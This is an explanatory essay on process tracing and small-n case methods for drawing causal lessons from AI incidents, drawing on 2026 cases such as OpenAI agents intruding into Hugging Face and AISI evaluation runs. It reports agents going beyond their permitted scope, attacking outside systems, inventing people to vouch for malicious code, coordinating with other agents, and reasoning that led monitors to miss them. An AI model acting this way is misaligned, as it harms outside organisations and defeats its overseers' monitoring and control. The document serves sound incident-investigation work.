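# Process tracing and small-n case methods for drawing causal lessons from AI incidents

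## What a causal lesson from an AI incident is, and which methods can supply one

Process tracing and small-n case methods are ways of working out why something happened when only one case, or a handful, is available. Political scientists did most to develop them, mainly to explain events such as wars and revolutions, but historians, doctors and accident investigators use the same style of reasoning. "Small-n" means that the number of cases, n, is too small for statistical estimation. Serious failures of AI systems fit that description. They are few, they differ a good deal from one another, and only some become public.

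In 2026, agents under test at OpenAI got into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and someone had to explain why it had happened and what to change. An investigator of such an incident has no table of comparable events to consult, and usually no known rate of failure against which to judge a remedy. The investigator does have detailed evidence, including logs, transcripts, configuration files and staff recollections. The methods differ in how they draw a conclusion about causes from that evidence, and their users disagree about how much that evidence can prove.

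### Incidents and near misses

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused, or contributed to, harm to people, property or the environment. A near miss is an event that could have led to harm but did not, either by luck or because a safeguard worked. An uneventful run, which methodologists call a negative case, is an occasion when the same kind of system ran under similar conditions and nothing went wrong.

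*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares current definitions of an AI incident and finds that they disagree on whether harm must have occurred. Under the definitions of the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, and of the EU's AI Act, only events with actual harm count. The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also include "near harm". California's SB 53 covers some conduct that only raises the risk of catastrophe, such as a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring. An agent that enters an outside company's systems without damaging anything could therefore appear in one register but not another, so the cases available for comparison depend on the definition each register uses.

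Calling an event an AI incident implies that an AI system helped cause it, which is often what is in dispute. The database's editors avoid prejudging this by accepting any "alleged" harm that implicates an AI system. That rule is sensible for gathering reports, but it means that a case's presence in the database is not evidence about its cause.

### What a lesson claims

When people talk about "the lesson" of an incident, they usually mean several claims at once. Suppose an agent under test reaches an outside company's server through a network connection that an engineer had misconfigured. One claim is that the misconfiguration caused this entry. This is a singular causal claim, which is about what caused one particular event rather than what tends to cause events of that kind.

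The claim that some measure would have prevented the entry is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had something been different. It does not follow from the claim about the cause. If the connection had been closed, the agent might have found another way out. A person watching the run live might have stopped it, though few people would name the lack of a watcher as the cause.

A further claim is that misconfigured connections will lead to such entries at other laboratories and with other agents, or that checking the connections will prevent them. Organisations pay for investigations largely to establish this general claim, but it is the claim that a single incident supports least.

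Courts have long had to distinguish general from specific causal claims. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) describes a suit that more than three thousand women brought against the drug company Pfizer in 2014, claiming that its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The plaintiffs had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes (general causation), and then that it had done so in the individual women (specific causation). The court found the general claim unproven for doses of 10, 20 and 40 mg and fit for consideration only at 80 mg. The specific claim failed in both of the cases that the plaintiffs had chosen for closer attention. An AI investigator tends to start with one event and work toward a general claim, but also needs separate evidence for the specific and general claims.

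Dawid and Musio trace the distinction behind the legal questions to the philosopher John Stuart Mill. Research on the *effects of causes* starts from an action and studies what would follow from it. For example, Juanita is considering Lipitor, worries about diabetes, and wants to know whether to take the drug. Research on the *causes of effects* starts from an outcome and studies what produced it. In this version, Juanita took 80 mg daily for three years, developed diabetes, and wants to know whether the drug was the cause. Both events are known, but nobody can observe whether one caused the other. Courts usually approach this question through the "but for" criterion, which *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) defines as follows. The exposure was a cause just when the outcome would not have occurred without it.

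Even perfect knowledge of effects may not be enough to answer the backward question of what caused a particular outcome. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 30 of every 100 runs when it has a certain permission, and in 10 of every 100 when it does not. The permission raises the risk, but it may not have caused the violation in a particular run. If every run that would go wrong without the permission would also go wrong with it, then 10 of the 30 violations would have happened anyway, and the chance that the permission made the difference is 20 in 30. If no run would go wrong both with and without the permission, the chance is 30 in 30. The counts are the same in both cases, so the "probability of causation" could be anywhere between two-thirds and one. Dawid and Musio conclude that information about further variables can narrow such an interval but cannot in general reduce it to a single value.

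That is a statistical reason to examine evidence from within the case. But *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures* (2026) points out that most statistical research on causation starts from causes and estimates their effects. People who study single events have had to draw on other traditions.

### Comparison, process tracing and counterfactual analysis

Comparison is the oldest of these traditions, and Mill gave it its classic form in *A System of Logic* (1843). His method of difference looks for two situations that are alike in every respect but one, where the outcome occurred in only one of them. The single difference is then the cause, or part of it. His method of agreement looks for situations that share the outcome and only one other circumstance. Mill warned that, for simplicity, he had first assumed that each effect has a single cause and does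 not mix with other effects. AI failures seldom fit these assumptions, since one failure may require a capable agent, a loose permission and a missing check together. Real cases also rarely differ in only one respect. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, values designs that match and contrast a few cases, but holds that they urgently need support from evidence within each case.

Process tracing supplies evidence of that sort. The researcher works out what traces each rival explanation of an outcome would have left, then looks for them, giving most weight to traces that only one explanation predicts. According to Dowding's *Process Tracing*, the political scientist Alexander George borrowed the term from cognitive psychology in 1979. Falleti's *Theory-Guided Process-Tracing in Comparative Politics* counts the definition in George's 1985 article with Timothy McKeown among the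 earliest explicit ones. George and Andrew Bennett developed the method in a 2005 book. Derek Beach and Rasmus Brun Pedersen published a guide to doing it well in 2013, as did Bennett and Jeffrey Checkel in 2015, and some later writers attach explicit probabilities to each piece of evidence. Checkel (2024), in *Process Analytics in Political Science*, complains that methodologists have refined only the analysis and neglect the work of getting good data.

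The researcher traces a causal mechanism, the linked steps by which a cause produces its effect. Philosophers disagree about the details, but Crasnow (2022), in *Process Tracing and Narrative Science*, finds that they broadly agree a mechanism has distinct parts, some organisation, and an activity through which the parts bring about the effect. The researcher therefore needs evidence both that each part was present and that one led to the next.

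Crasnow's example is Elisabeth Wood's study of the civil war in El Salvador, where about a third of the rural poor took part in the insurgency even though it was very dangerous and they had little to gain. In more than 200 interviews, participants spoke of moral commitment, defiance and pride in making history, while those who had stayed out did not. Participation also rose after the government used violence against strikers, which is hard to explain if people joined for expected gain. The argument is persuasive, though it relies heavily on what people later said about their own motives.

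In counterfactual analysis, the investigator imagines the event without one of its elements and reasons about what would have followed. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argued that analysts with few cases and many variables have to reason this way because they lack the actual cases that a comparison would require. Imagined cases are easy to invent, so a counterfactual about an AI incident is credible only to the extent that the investigator knows how the steps of the event were connected. The method therefore depends a good deal on process tracing or on being able to rerun the system.

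### Accident investigation in engineering

Engineers address the same question with other tools, such as fault trees. The analyst puts the failure at the top of the tree and works down through the combinations of events that could have produced it, joining events with "and" where all of them are necessary and "or" where any one would be enough.

*Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a chapter of Chris Johnson's handbook on accident reporting, applies several such tools to a fire on the bulk carrier Nanticoke in July 1999. Fuel leaked from a generator's filter and ignited on a hot surface. The leak and the heat source were each necessary for the fire and together sufficient. But the heat might have come from either an exposed tap on the cylinder head or an uncovered exhaust manifold, and it was impossible to tell which. A fault tree can show both possibilities. Multilinear events sequencing,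 in which analysts chart who or what did what and when, has no equivalent of "or". The chart for the Nanticoke therefore lists the ignition under the generator as a whole and doesn't show that the exact heat source is unknown.

The overlap with political science is large. Johnson separates the causal factors of an individual incident from the root causes that threaten future safety, which is close to the distinction between singular and general claims. He also uses counterfactual reasoning to tell causal factors from background. An engineer usually has drawings that show how the plant should work, but no such drawings exist for the decisions of a language model, whose behaviour comes from training.

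Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, objects to the chain-of-events model behind most of these tools. In her systems approach, an accident can happen even if no component breaks. She attributes such accidents to a failure of control, in which software, procedures, managers and regulators did not keep the interactions between parts within the necessary limits. Investigators using this approach look for causes higher up in the organisation, which is often the right place to look. This arguably also makes it harder to say which of the many contributing conditions made the difference.

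Researchers have begun to apply such methods to AI. Sidhu and colleagues cite 2024 work in which Simon Mylius drew fault trees for AI incidents, using language models to infer candidate causes from the reports. They also cite a 2025 framework by Ezell and colleagues for incidents involving AI agents. The framework covers system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as access to tools, and cognitive errors such as misreading a request. Schemes like these help investigators consider each kind of cause. Process tracing adds most when investigators choose among the candidate causes, which requires evidence that distinguishes between them.

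### The dispute over single cases

Methodologists have argued for thirty years over whether one case can test a causal explanation. In *Designing Social Inquiry*, King, Keohane and Verba (1994) held that quantitative and qualitative research share one logic of inference, under which a single observation cannot test a causal explanation. They argued that with one observation, a researcher cannot distinguish the favoured explanation from an alternative that turns up during the study, measurement error may decide the result, and chance may have produced an outcome that a sound theory would not predict.

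They also gave a formula, from a simple linear model, for the number of observations a study needs:

n = σ² / [(1 − R²) × S² × V]

Here σ² is the variation in the outcome that remains unexplained, and R² measures how closely the suspected cause correlates with the other factors in the study. S² is how much the suspected cause varies from case to case, and V is the uncertainty about its effect that the researcher will tolerate. Under the easiest conditions, they put the number of cases needed at more than five and fewer than twenty. AI incidents are far from those conditions. They differ for many unknown reasons, which raises σ². Loose permissions and weak monitoring may well occur together, which would raise R². If the suspected cause was present in every available case, S² is zero and no number of such cases will be enough.

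King and colleagues also argued that what people call a case normally contains many observations, because a theory has implications for much besides the final outcome. A theory of why the dinosaurs died out, for instance, has implications for the chemistry of rocks. They welcomed process tracing as a way to find more observations but judged it "unlikely to yield strong causal inferences", since several mechanisms may be at work at once. According to Checkel, their book helped provoke the later work on mechanisms because it left so little room for process.

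Brady, Collier and Seawright (2006), in *Toward a Pluralistic Vision of Methodology*, defend the view that evidence from inside a case is different in kind. A "data-set observation" is a row in a table, with one case's scores on every variable. A "causal-process observation" is a piece of information about context, process or mechanism, and it has no place in the table. Suppose an investigator suspects that a change to the network settings let an agent out, and then finds a log entry that places the agent outside an hour before the change. That entry disposes of the explanation for this incident, and data on ninety other incidents would add little. (The worry about measurement survives, of course: the clock may have been wrong.)

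This disagreement is partly about terminology, since King and colleagues could count the log entry as an observation too. The rest is about whether the strength of evidence comes from the number of observations or from how badly a given observation fits the rival explanations. For a single incident, fit seems to matter more, because even a hundred log entries don't help the investigator choose between explanations if every explanation predicts them.

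In *A Tale of Two Cultures*, Mahoney and Goertz (2006) attribute much of the misunderstanding to a difference in aims. They note that King and colleagues define causality in terms of the effects of causes and never discuss the causes of effects. But asking why the space shuttle Challenger exploded is asking for the cause of an effect, and the physicist Richard Feynman did not consider that question unscientific when he testified before Congress.

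The political scientist Nathaniel Beck raised a harder objection, which Brady and colleagues report. He accepted that causal-process observations may help to explain a single event, but denied that they support claims about general phenomena. Brady and colleagues disagree, pointing to astronomy, palaeontology and epidemiology, where such evidence has contributed to general conclusions. In the epidemiological examples, however, researchers also had large data sets, which investigators of AI incidents seldom have. Beck's objection therefore considerably weakens claims about other systems, but has little effect on claims about what caused one incident.

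Shively, another contributor to the same exchange, noted that a case with an extreme outcome often reached it for unusual reasons, so studying it closely will reveal causes that are correct but peculiar to that case. Many AI incidents attract investigation because they are extreme, so an investigator could explain one perfectly and still learn something that applies to hardly any other system.

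## Choosing which incidents, near misses and uneventful runs to study

Investigators of AI failures rarely choose their first case, because they have to explain whatever went wrong. But they do choose which other incidents, near misses or uneventful runs to compare it with, and a poor choice can make a harmless feature look like a cause.

An evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, illustrates the range of cases available to study. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 attempts in July 2026 at a security challenge that required an agent to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block cyberattacks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most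 serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A project maintainer refused the code. AISI calls this episode an incident, but it found no evidence of real-world harm, so the episode is closer to a near miss.

### Defining the set of possible cases

The first decision is what counts as one case. AISI's evaluation could supply 19 cases (the actions), 10 (the runs) or just one. AISI warns that the 19 actions were not separate incidents, since most of them came from one agent's sustained line of activity. Treating them as 19 independent failures would mean counting the same causes repeatedly. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of 18 AI incidents, groups incidents that share an organisation, an environment and a chronology,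 and does not treat those within a group as independent replications. The best unit depends on the question. The action is probably the best unit for studying why an agent invents a false reviewer, while the run is best for studying the effect of open internet access, because an agent has that access for the whole run.

The second decision is which uneventful runs to include. In *The Possibility Principle*, Mahoney and Goertz (2004) argue that an uneventful case is informative only if the outcome was possible. Under their rule of inclusion, a case is relevant if at least one suspected cause was present. Under their rule of exclusion, which takes priority, a case is irrelevant if it had a feature known to rule out the outcome. For example, if the outcome is an intrusion into another company's systems, a chat session with no tools and no network connection is irrelevant.

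Ignoring the rule can make an irrelevant factor look like a cause. Suppose that 10 of 100 runs with a loose permission end in an intrusion, and so do 10 of 100 runs without it, so the permission makes no difference. If we then add 900 runs that had neither the permission nor a network connection, the intrusion rate without the permission drops to 10 in 1,000, and the permission appears to make an intrusion ten times as likely.

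The weakness of excluding runs in which an incident was impossible is that someone has to know what was possible. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face from an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. A laboratory that excluded runs because its network diagram showed them as sealed would have discarded the relevant ones. It seems safer to exclude a run only when someone has checked the barrier, and to keep doubtful runs in a separate group.

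### Picking cases from the set

Random selection guards against bias in large samples, but it often gives an unrepresentative set when there are only a handful of cases, as Seawright and Gerring (2008) point out in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*. Five runs drawn at random from AISI's 122 would include no eventful run about 65% of the time. Seawright and Gerring therefore recommend choosing cases deliberately, by how each one relates to a general expectation about causes, ideally a statistical model of the whole population. A typical case lies close to what the model predicts, and a deviant case lies far from it. Investigators of AI incidents rarely have such a model, but they can use a clearly stated hypothesis instead.

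One hypothesis from AISI's evaluation is that an unsolvable task leads an agent to go out of bounds. In a number of runs, an error in the task prompt led the agent to believe there was no solution within the intended scope. A typical case would be one of these runs in which the agent then went out of bounds. Studying it closely could show how the error led to that behavior, for instance whether the agent tried the permitted routes first.

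A deviant case is more useful for finding a cause that the hypothesis has left out. AISI found some runs in which the agent had the instructions it needed and still acted this way, and concluded that impossible tasks do not fully explain the behaviour. The opposite kind of deviant case is a run in which the agent had the faulty prompt but stayed within bounds. Such runs attract little attention because nothing happened, but they may be the best place to learn what keeps an agent within bounds.

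The political scientist Harry Eckstein described most-likely and least-likely cases in 1975. In a most-likely case, every other condition favours the predicted outcome, so if the outcome doesn't occur, that counts heavily against the explanation. For the unsolvable-task hypothesis, that would be a run with the faulty prompt, an open connection, no filters and a model that often breaks rules. In a least-likely case, the other conditions work against the outcome. If a cautious model given a clear statement of scope still went outside it when its task was unsolvable, the hypothesis would gain a good deal of support.

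This reasoning works best when causes act reliably, but language models behave differently from one run to the next. Mythos 5 stayed within bounds in 34 of its 43 runs for AISI, so a single uneventful run under "most-likely" conditions is weak evidence against a causal hypothesis. An investigator who uses this kind of crucial case needs to repeat it many times.

In 2007 Gerring added the pathway case, in which the suspected cause seems to account for the outcome and other known causes do not. A statistical model predicts such a case well with the suspected cause included and badly without it. The investigator can therefore trace one mechanism without others getting in the way. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, went out of bounds in only one of its 35 runs for AISI. If that run had the faulty prompt, it would be a candidate pathway case for the unsolvable-task hypothesis, and a better choice than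 a Mythos 5 run, because Sol's general tendencies explain so little of what happened.

### Studying only the failures

To make any of these choices, the investigator needs to see both eventful and uneventful runs, but often only the failures are on file. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), the political scientist Barbara Geddes showed how misleading it can be to study only cases with the same outcome. Scholars had noticed that governments in fast-growing economies such as South Korea and Taiwan repressed labour unions, and inferred that repression helped growth. When Geddes looked at a wider range of developing countries, the relationship largely disappeared, because many slow-growing countries repressed unions too.

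It is easy to make the same error when studying agents. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 runs, 900 have a feature X, such as a prompt that does not say which systems are off limits. Ten runs fail, and nine of those have X.

| | Failed | Uneventful | Total | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With X | 9 | 891 | 900 | 1% |
| Without X | 1 | 99 | 100 | 1% |

Someone who reads only the ten failure reports will find X in 90% of them and will probably recommend getting rid of it. But X is present in 90% of all runs, and the failure rate is the same without it. The calculation that exposes this is an odds ratio:

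(failures with X ÷ failures without X) ÷ (uneventful runs with X ÷ uneventful runs without X) = (9 ÷ 1) ÷ (891 ÷ 99) = 1

A ratio of 1 means no association. The second bracket requires only the proportion of uneventful runs that have X, which an investigator can estimate from a modest random sample. Epidemiologists do the same in case-control studies, where they compare patients with a sample of people who did not fall ill. If only half of the sampled uneventful runs had X, the odds ratio would be 9, and the same ten failure reports would be evidence of a serious problem. So an investigator with ten failures and time to read a hundred more transcripts should spend much of that time on uneventful runs.

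This error is easy to make with real incident reports. In July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had got into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic reported in September that one outside partner had built all four tests, that all four prompts said the model had no internet access, and that none said which systems were in scope. Each of these is a plausible cause, but how strongly to suspect it depends on how common it was among the uneventful runs, which can't be determined from the four incidents alone. Lemieux and Abouzeid acknowledge the same limit in their own 18 incidents. They say that the set was selected by both outcome and disclosure, that it includes no uneventful cases, and that only AISI's report gives the number of runs in which a failure could have happened.

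*Claiming Too Much* (Collier, Mahoney and Seawright, 2004) argues that methodologists had stretched the warning about selection too far. Geddes's problem arises when a researcher infers a cause from a pattern across cases. Process tracing of a failure does not rely on such a pattern or estimate a rate. If network logs show that an agent's traffic left through a particular open connection, then the agent used that connection in this run, even if many other runs left the same connection open without harm.

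This reply seems right for singular causal claims, and failures alone can also test the general claim that X is necessary for failure, since a single failure without X refutes it. But an investigator who has seen only failures cannot tell how often the same conditions are harmless, so cannot say how many failures a remedy would prevent. Seeing only failures also makes the evidence within a case harder to interpret. Suppose the agent's reasoning trace contains the remark that its next step will work whether or not the target is real. This would be a good sign of recklessness if agents hardly ever wrote such things in uneventful runs, but if they write them all the time, the remark does little to explain the failure. So even an investigator who wants to explain only one event needs some uneventful runs, to learn which of its details are unusual.

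### Near misses

Near misses can provide more cases to study when accidents are rare. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, asked how organisations can learn from events that are very rare or have never happened to them. They suggest examining each event in more detail and from more points of view, and treating it as one of several possible outcomes so that organisations can learn from the others too. For example, an airline that has had no collisions still has a record of aircraft passing too close to each other. Because these events are more common than collisions, the airline can learn more about its risk from them than from the absence of collisions.

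March and his colleagues also saw that a near miss between aircraft can be read as evidence that the system is dangerous, because the aircraft nearly collided, or that it works, because the pilots avoided the collision. They distinguished reliable learning, in which an organisation arrives at a shared and stable interpretation, from valid learning, in which the interpretation helps it to predict and control events. Learning can easily be reliable without being valid, as when an organisation agrees on a comforting but false interpretation.

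Experiments suggest that people tend to find near misses reassuring. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to judge a manager who had skipped checks before launching an unmanned spacecraft. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions of the story, but the outcomes differed. In one, the mission succeeded. In another, a design flaw caused trouble and the mission survived only because of a lucky alignment with the sun. In the third, the same flaw destroyed the mission. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one and well above the one who had failed. In a second task, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather. Those who knew that earlier rovers had come through similar conditions unharmed took the risk more often, although everyone was given the same odds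 of damage. The near misses seem to have made the choice feel less dangerous without changing the estimate of the danger.

The way a near miss is described affects how people respond to it. In later experiments, some about hurricanes, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people became more cautious when a near miss came with vivid signs of how close the damage had been, and less cautious when they learned only that they had escaped. A near-miss report should therefore describe how harm was avoided and how easily it could have happened.

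Similarly, in Anthropic's investigation, one of its models broke into a company's application, then recognised that the target was real and stopped. In July Anthropic listed this among its grounds for "cautious optimism". By September Anthropic had rerun the model from points in the same transcript and found that it usually carried on attacking, so Anthropic now thought the stop "may have been a lucky outcome". The stop had looked like a safeguard working but was partly chance, which the single transcript could not have shown.

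Aviation has gone furthest in collecting near misses. It started after a TWA airliner hit a mountain in December 1974 on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the same terrain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The US aviation regulator then set up a national reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the body that could punish them. Since 1976 the scheme has instead been run by NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences. Except in cases of accidents or crimes, NASA staff remove names from the reports, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that the pilot reports within ten days.

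The scheme can reveal hazards but is poor at measuring them, because people choose whether to report, and a change in the number of reports may reflect a publicity campaign or a new form as much as a change in danger. NASA warns users not to treat the counts as rates. An AI version would have a further difficulty, because organisations running AI agents may not know that something went wrong, whereas a pilot usually does. Anthropic did not know about its incidents until it searched old transcripts, and neither of the two affected organisations it had reached by late July had noticed the intrusions.

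Collecting near misses also relies on the assumption that they have the same causes as the accidents they resemble. The safety engineer Herbert Heinrich popularised this idea in 1931 with a pyramid of 300 harmless accidents and 29 minor injuries for every major injury. Later safety researchers objected that workplaces had cut minor injuries sharply without a matching fall in deaths, which suggests that minor injuries and deaths often have different causes. For AI agents, the assumption is more plausible when the near miss and the incident follow the same path until a late stage, when a barrier holds in the near miss but fails in the incident.

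Calling an event a near miss also means claiming that harm would have followed if some barrier had been absent, and that claim may be wrong. In AISI's most serious run, the obvious barrier was the maintainer who refused the code, but there were others. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces a timeline from AISI's technical report that includes an outsider who ran the code and then warned publicly that it was malware. The outsider ran it in an isolated environment, to which the agent briefly gained access. The security firm Red Sky Alliance adds that GitHub, the site hosting the project, holds automated checks on a first-time contributor's code until a maintainer approves them. If the maintainer had been careless, the code might have reached users, or the public warning might have stopped it anyway. AISI judged that in several cases the margin was narrow and rested on human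 vigilance, which is reasonable but cannot be confirmed from what actually happened.

The label "near miss" is even less certain when no particular barrier prevented the harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a review of recent internal tests that found several misconfigured sandboxes, the isolated environments in which agents run. Models had used these faults but had not compromised any outside system. Those runs were near misses only if the faults could have led further. If they could not, the exclusion rule applies and the runs provide no evidence about intrusions. For each supposed near miss, an investigator should therefore record which barrier held and any evidence that harm would otherwise have followed.

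### What 10 runs in 122 can support

AISI's report gives a denominator, which investigators of AI incidents nearly always lack. Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5 to 14.4% by Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions. This rate is for a particular mixture of models, and the mixture matters a great deal. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts Mythos 5's share at 9 of 43 runs. Combining that with AISI's totals gives the following breakdown.

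| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4–35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5–14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8.0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5–14.4% |

The pooled 8.2% in the bottom row of the table mainly reflects how often AISI chose to run Mythos 5, and it doesn't describe any single model. If AISI had run all seven models equally often, with the same rate for each model, the pooled figure would have been about 3.4%.

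The intervals are also too narrow, because the formula treats the runs as independent and some were not. AISI reports that one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and that later agents found and used them. Misconduct in one run therefore made misconduct in later runs easier. The runs also differed in how long they had to go wrong. The most serious run lasted more than 34 hours, but AISI terminated all runs when it discovered the problem, so any that started late had less time. A rate per hour might therefore look quite different from a rate per run.

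The 122 runs show that the behaviour can occur under these conditions, and that it occurred in more than one run. They are also fairly good evidence that Mythos 5 was more prone to it than the other models in the same evaluation. They do not give a rate for ordinary use, where the filters are on and few people ask an agent to break into anything. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. The runs also do not show that harm is rare. With no known harm in 122 runs, the same formula gives an upper bound of about 3% on the rate of harm, and the absence of harm depended partly on alert strangers, who may not be present in the next evaluation.

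AISI's own follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), shows how much such figures depend on the setting. It put eight models through 100 simulated security challenges, each opening with a summary of earlier failed attempts, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 in none. Mythos 5's rate for this one serious act was almost three times its July rate for unsanctioned actions of any kind. The scenarios resembled most-likely cases, so they suit a study of how the behaviour arises, but the percentages are a poor guide to how often it occurs elsewhere. The zeros also need careful interpretation, at least for the newer Anthropic models, which more often suspected that they were in an alignment test.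 Their restraint may not carry over to situations that look real.

### What 141,006 runs and 481 million transcripts can support

Anthropic got its denominators by searching old records. After OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, it reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have obtained internet access and found three incidents across six runs. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation group, it found more transcripts with internet access that its first search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. It first flagged 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and a Claude model then reviewed them. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or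 greater severity.

By Anthropic's account, it Anthropic knew of all four incidents before it began scanning 481 million transcripts, and the scan found no fifth. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported instead that finding the incidents had required the scan.

The calculated rate of intrusions depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, although the models had done almost exactly the same things. Most of the difference comes from adding transcripts in which an intrusion was unlikely or impossible, the mistake that Mahoney and Goertz's exclusion rule guards against. The units also differ, because the larger total includes logs from subagents (helper agents that a main agent starts), and one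 run can produce several of those.

The 141,006 runs come closer to a useful denominator because Anthropic chose them for the possibility of internet access, but a model that could have obtained access did not necessarily have an open connection. The number of runs with an open connection would be a better denominator for studying what models do with one. The first search also missed some of the runs it was meant to cover, so "three incidents" was a minimum.

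The larger scan is better evidence of how completely the search finds incidents than of how often they occur. It covered far more material and recovered all four known incidents, but by the formula above, a search that misses nearly half of all incidents could still have found all four. The searchers also already knew what those four looked like, and an unfamiliar kind of incident would be harder to spot.

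The search method can also affect which kinds of failure it finds. Anthropic tested separate monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed its most serious incident, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that everything was a simulation. The large scan did catch that run. Still, if a reviewing model tends to accept plausible justifications, the search will miss the failures with the most plausible ones, and an investigator will underestimate how often such reasoning accompanies an intrusion.

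The scan's result covered only cases at least as severe as the four already known, so it doesn't show how many milder ones there were. Those milder cases may be the most valuable transcripts in the archive for studying causes, since they would include runs in which a model reached the internet and turned back, or began an attack and was stopped by a barrier. Lemieux and Abouzeid argue that an adequate reporting system would count contained cases as well as failures. With such a count, an investigator could compare intrusions with runs that had come just as close, which would be much fairer than comparing them with 481 million transcripts of mostly unrelated work.

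## Reconstructing what happened from logs, reasoning traces and testimony

Before testing any explanation, an investigator has to establish what happened and in what order. Mistakes at this stage are hard to undo. A wrong date can make a cause seem to come after its effect, and a step that nobody recorded can be left out of the explanation.

The intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful case because several parties with different interests reconstructed it. OpenAI worked largely from its own records, while Hugging Face combined its platform logs with agent logs it had recovered from an outside machine. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied agent transcripts at OpenAI's offices. Another group later worked from traces the agents had left in public.

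### Fixing the outcome and building the sequence

Reconstruction starts with defining the outcome. "OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face" could mean that agents left their sandbox, that they broke into Hugging Face's systems, or that OpenAI took more than a week to notice. These have different causes and dates. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), whose summary Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions over some four and a half days. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* spreads the same actions over two and a half days, which is roughly how long the agents spent inside Hugging Face's own systems. A single event with a known time is a better starting point. For example, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, one of its agents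 is first known to have run commands on Hugging Face's production systems at 16:07 UTC on July 11.

Each earlier and later step then needs a date, a source and a note of where the source's information came from. Some dates are estimates. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, OpenAI gave Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) transcripts with approximate start and end times for each run but no times for the actions in between. The three researchers estimated the missing times and checked their method against exact times for 20 actions. Their estimates are probably good enough to order events by the hour, but they would not be a sound basis for deciding which of two agents acted first when the actions were only a few minutes apart.

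When sources disagree, the sequence should keep both versions. OpenAI says an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials on July 10, while Wijk and colleagues mention two that worked. This difference hardly matters to the cause of the intrusion, but an investigator can't always know in advance which differences will matter.

A timeline should mark its gaps as separate entries, because readers tend to assume that a list without them shows a complete causal chain. Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, many of the agents stopped at the same moment. By early that day, all eleven agents that Wijk and colleagues ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack were gone. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them, but they don't know what it was, and OpenAI's chronology does not mention it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. A timeline that left out the unexplained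 stop would overstate how much Hugging Face's defenders did to end the attack.

It also helps to separate the question of who acted from the question of why. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it had reconstructed a timeline from more than 17,000 recorded events but still did not know whose agents had acted. It suggested either a commercial model that someone had tricked past its safeguards or an unrestricted model that anyone could download. Both guesses were wrong, since OpenAI had been testing its own models with some safeguards switched off. The mistake did little damage because Hugging Face had presented the guess separately from the actions. Hugging Face later inferred that the agents' motive was to steal test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues dispute this.

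### The evidence to ask for

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list the evidence that an investigator of an agent incident needs:

- **Activity logs** cover everything that went into and came out of the agent, including prompts, web pages, tool results, reasoning traces, actions and times. The scaffolding, which is the code connecting the model to its tools, needs logs too, since a fault there can hide something from the model.
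- **System documentation and access** include the exact model version, its settings and a history of recent changes. For a serious incident, investigators may also need access to the model itself.
- **Tool information** covers what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent gained access to it, and what errors occurred.

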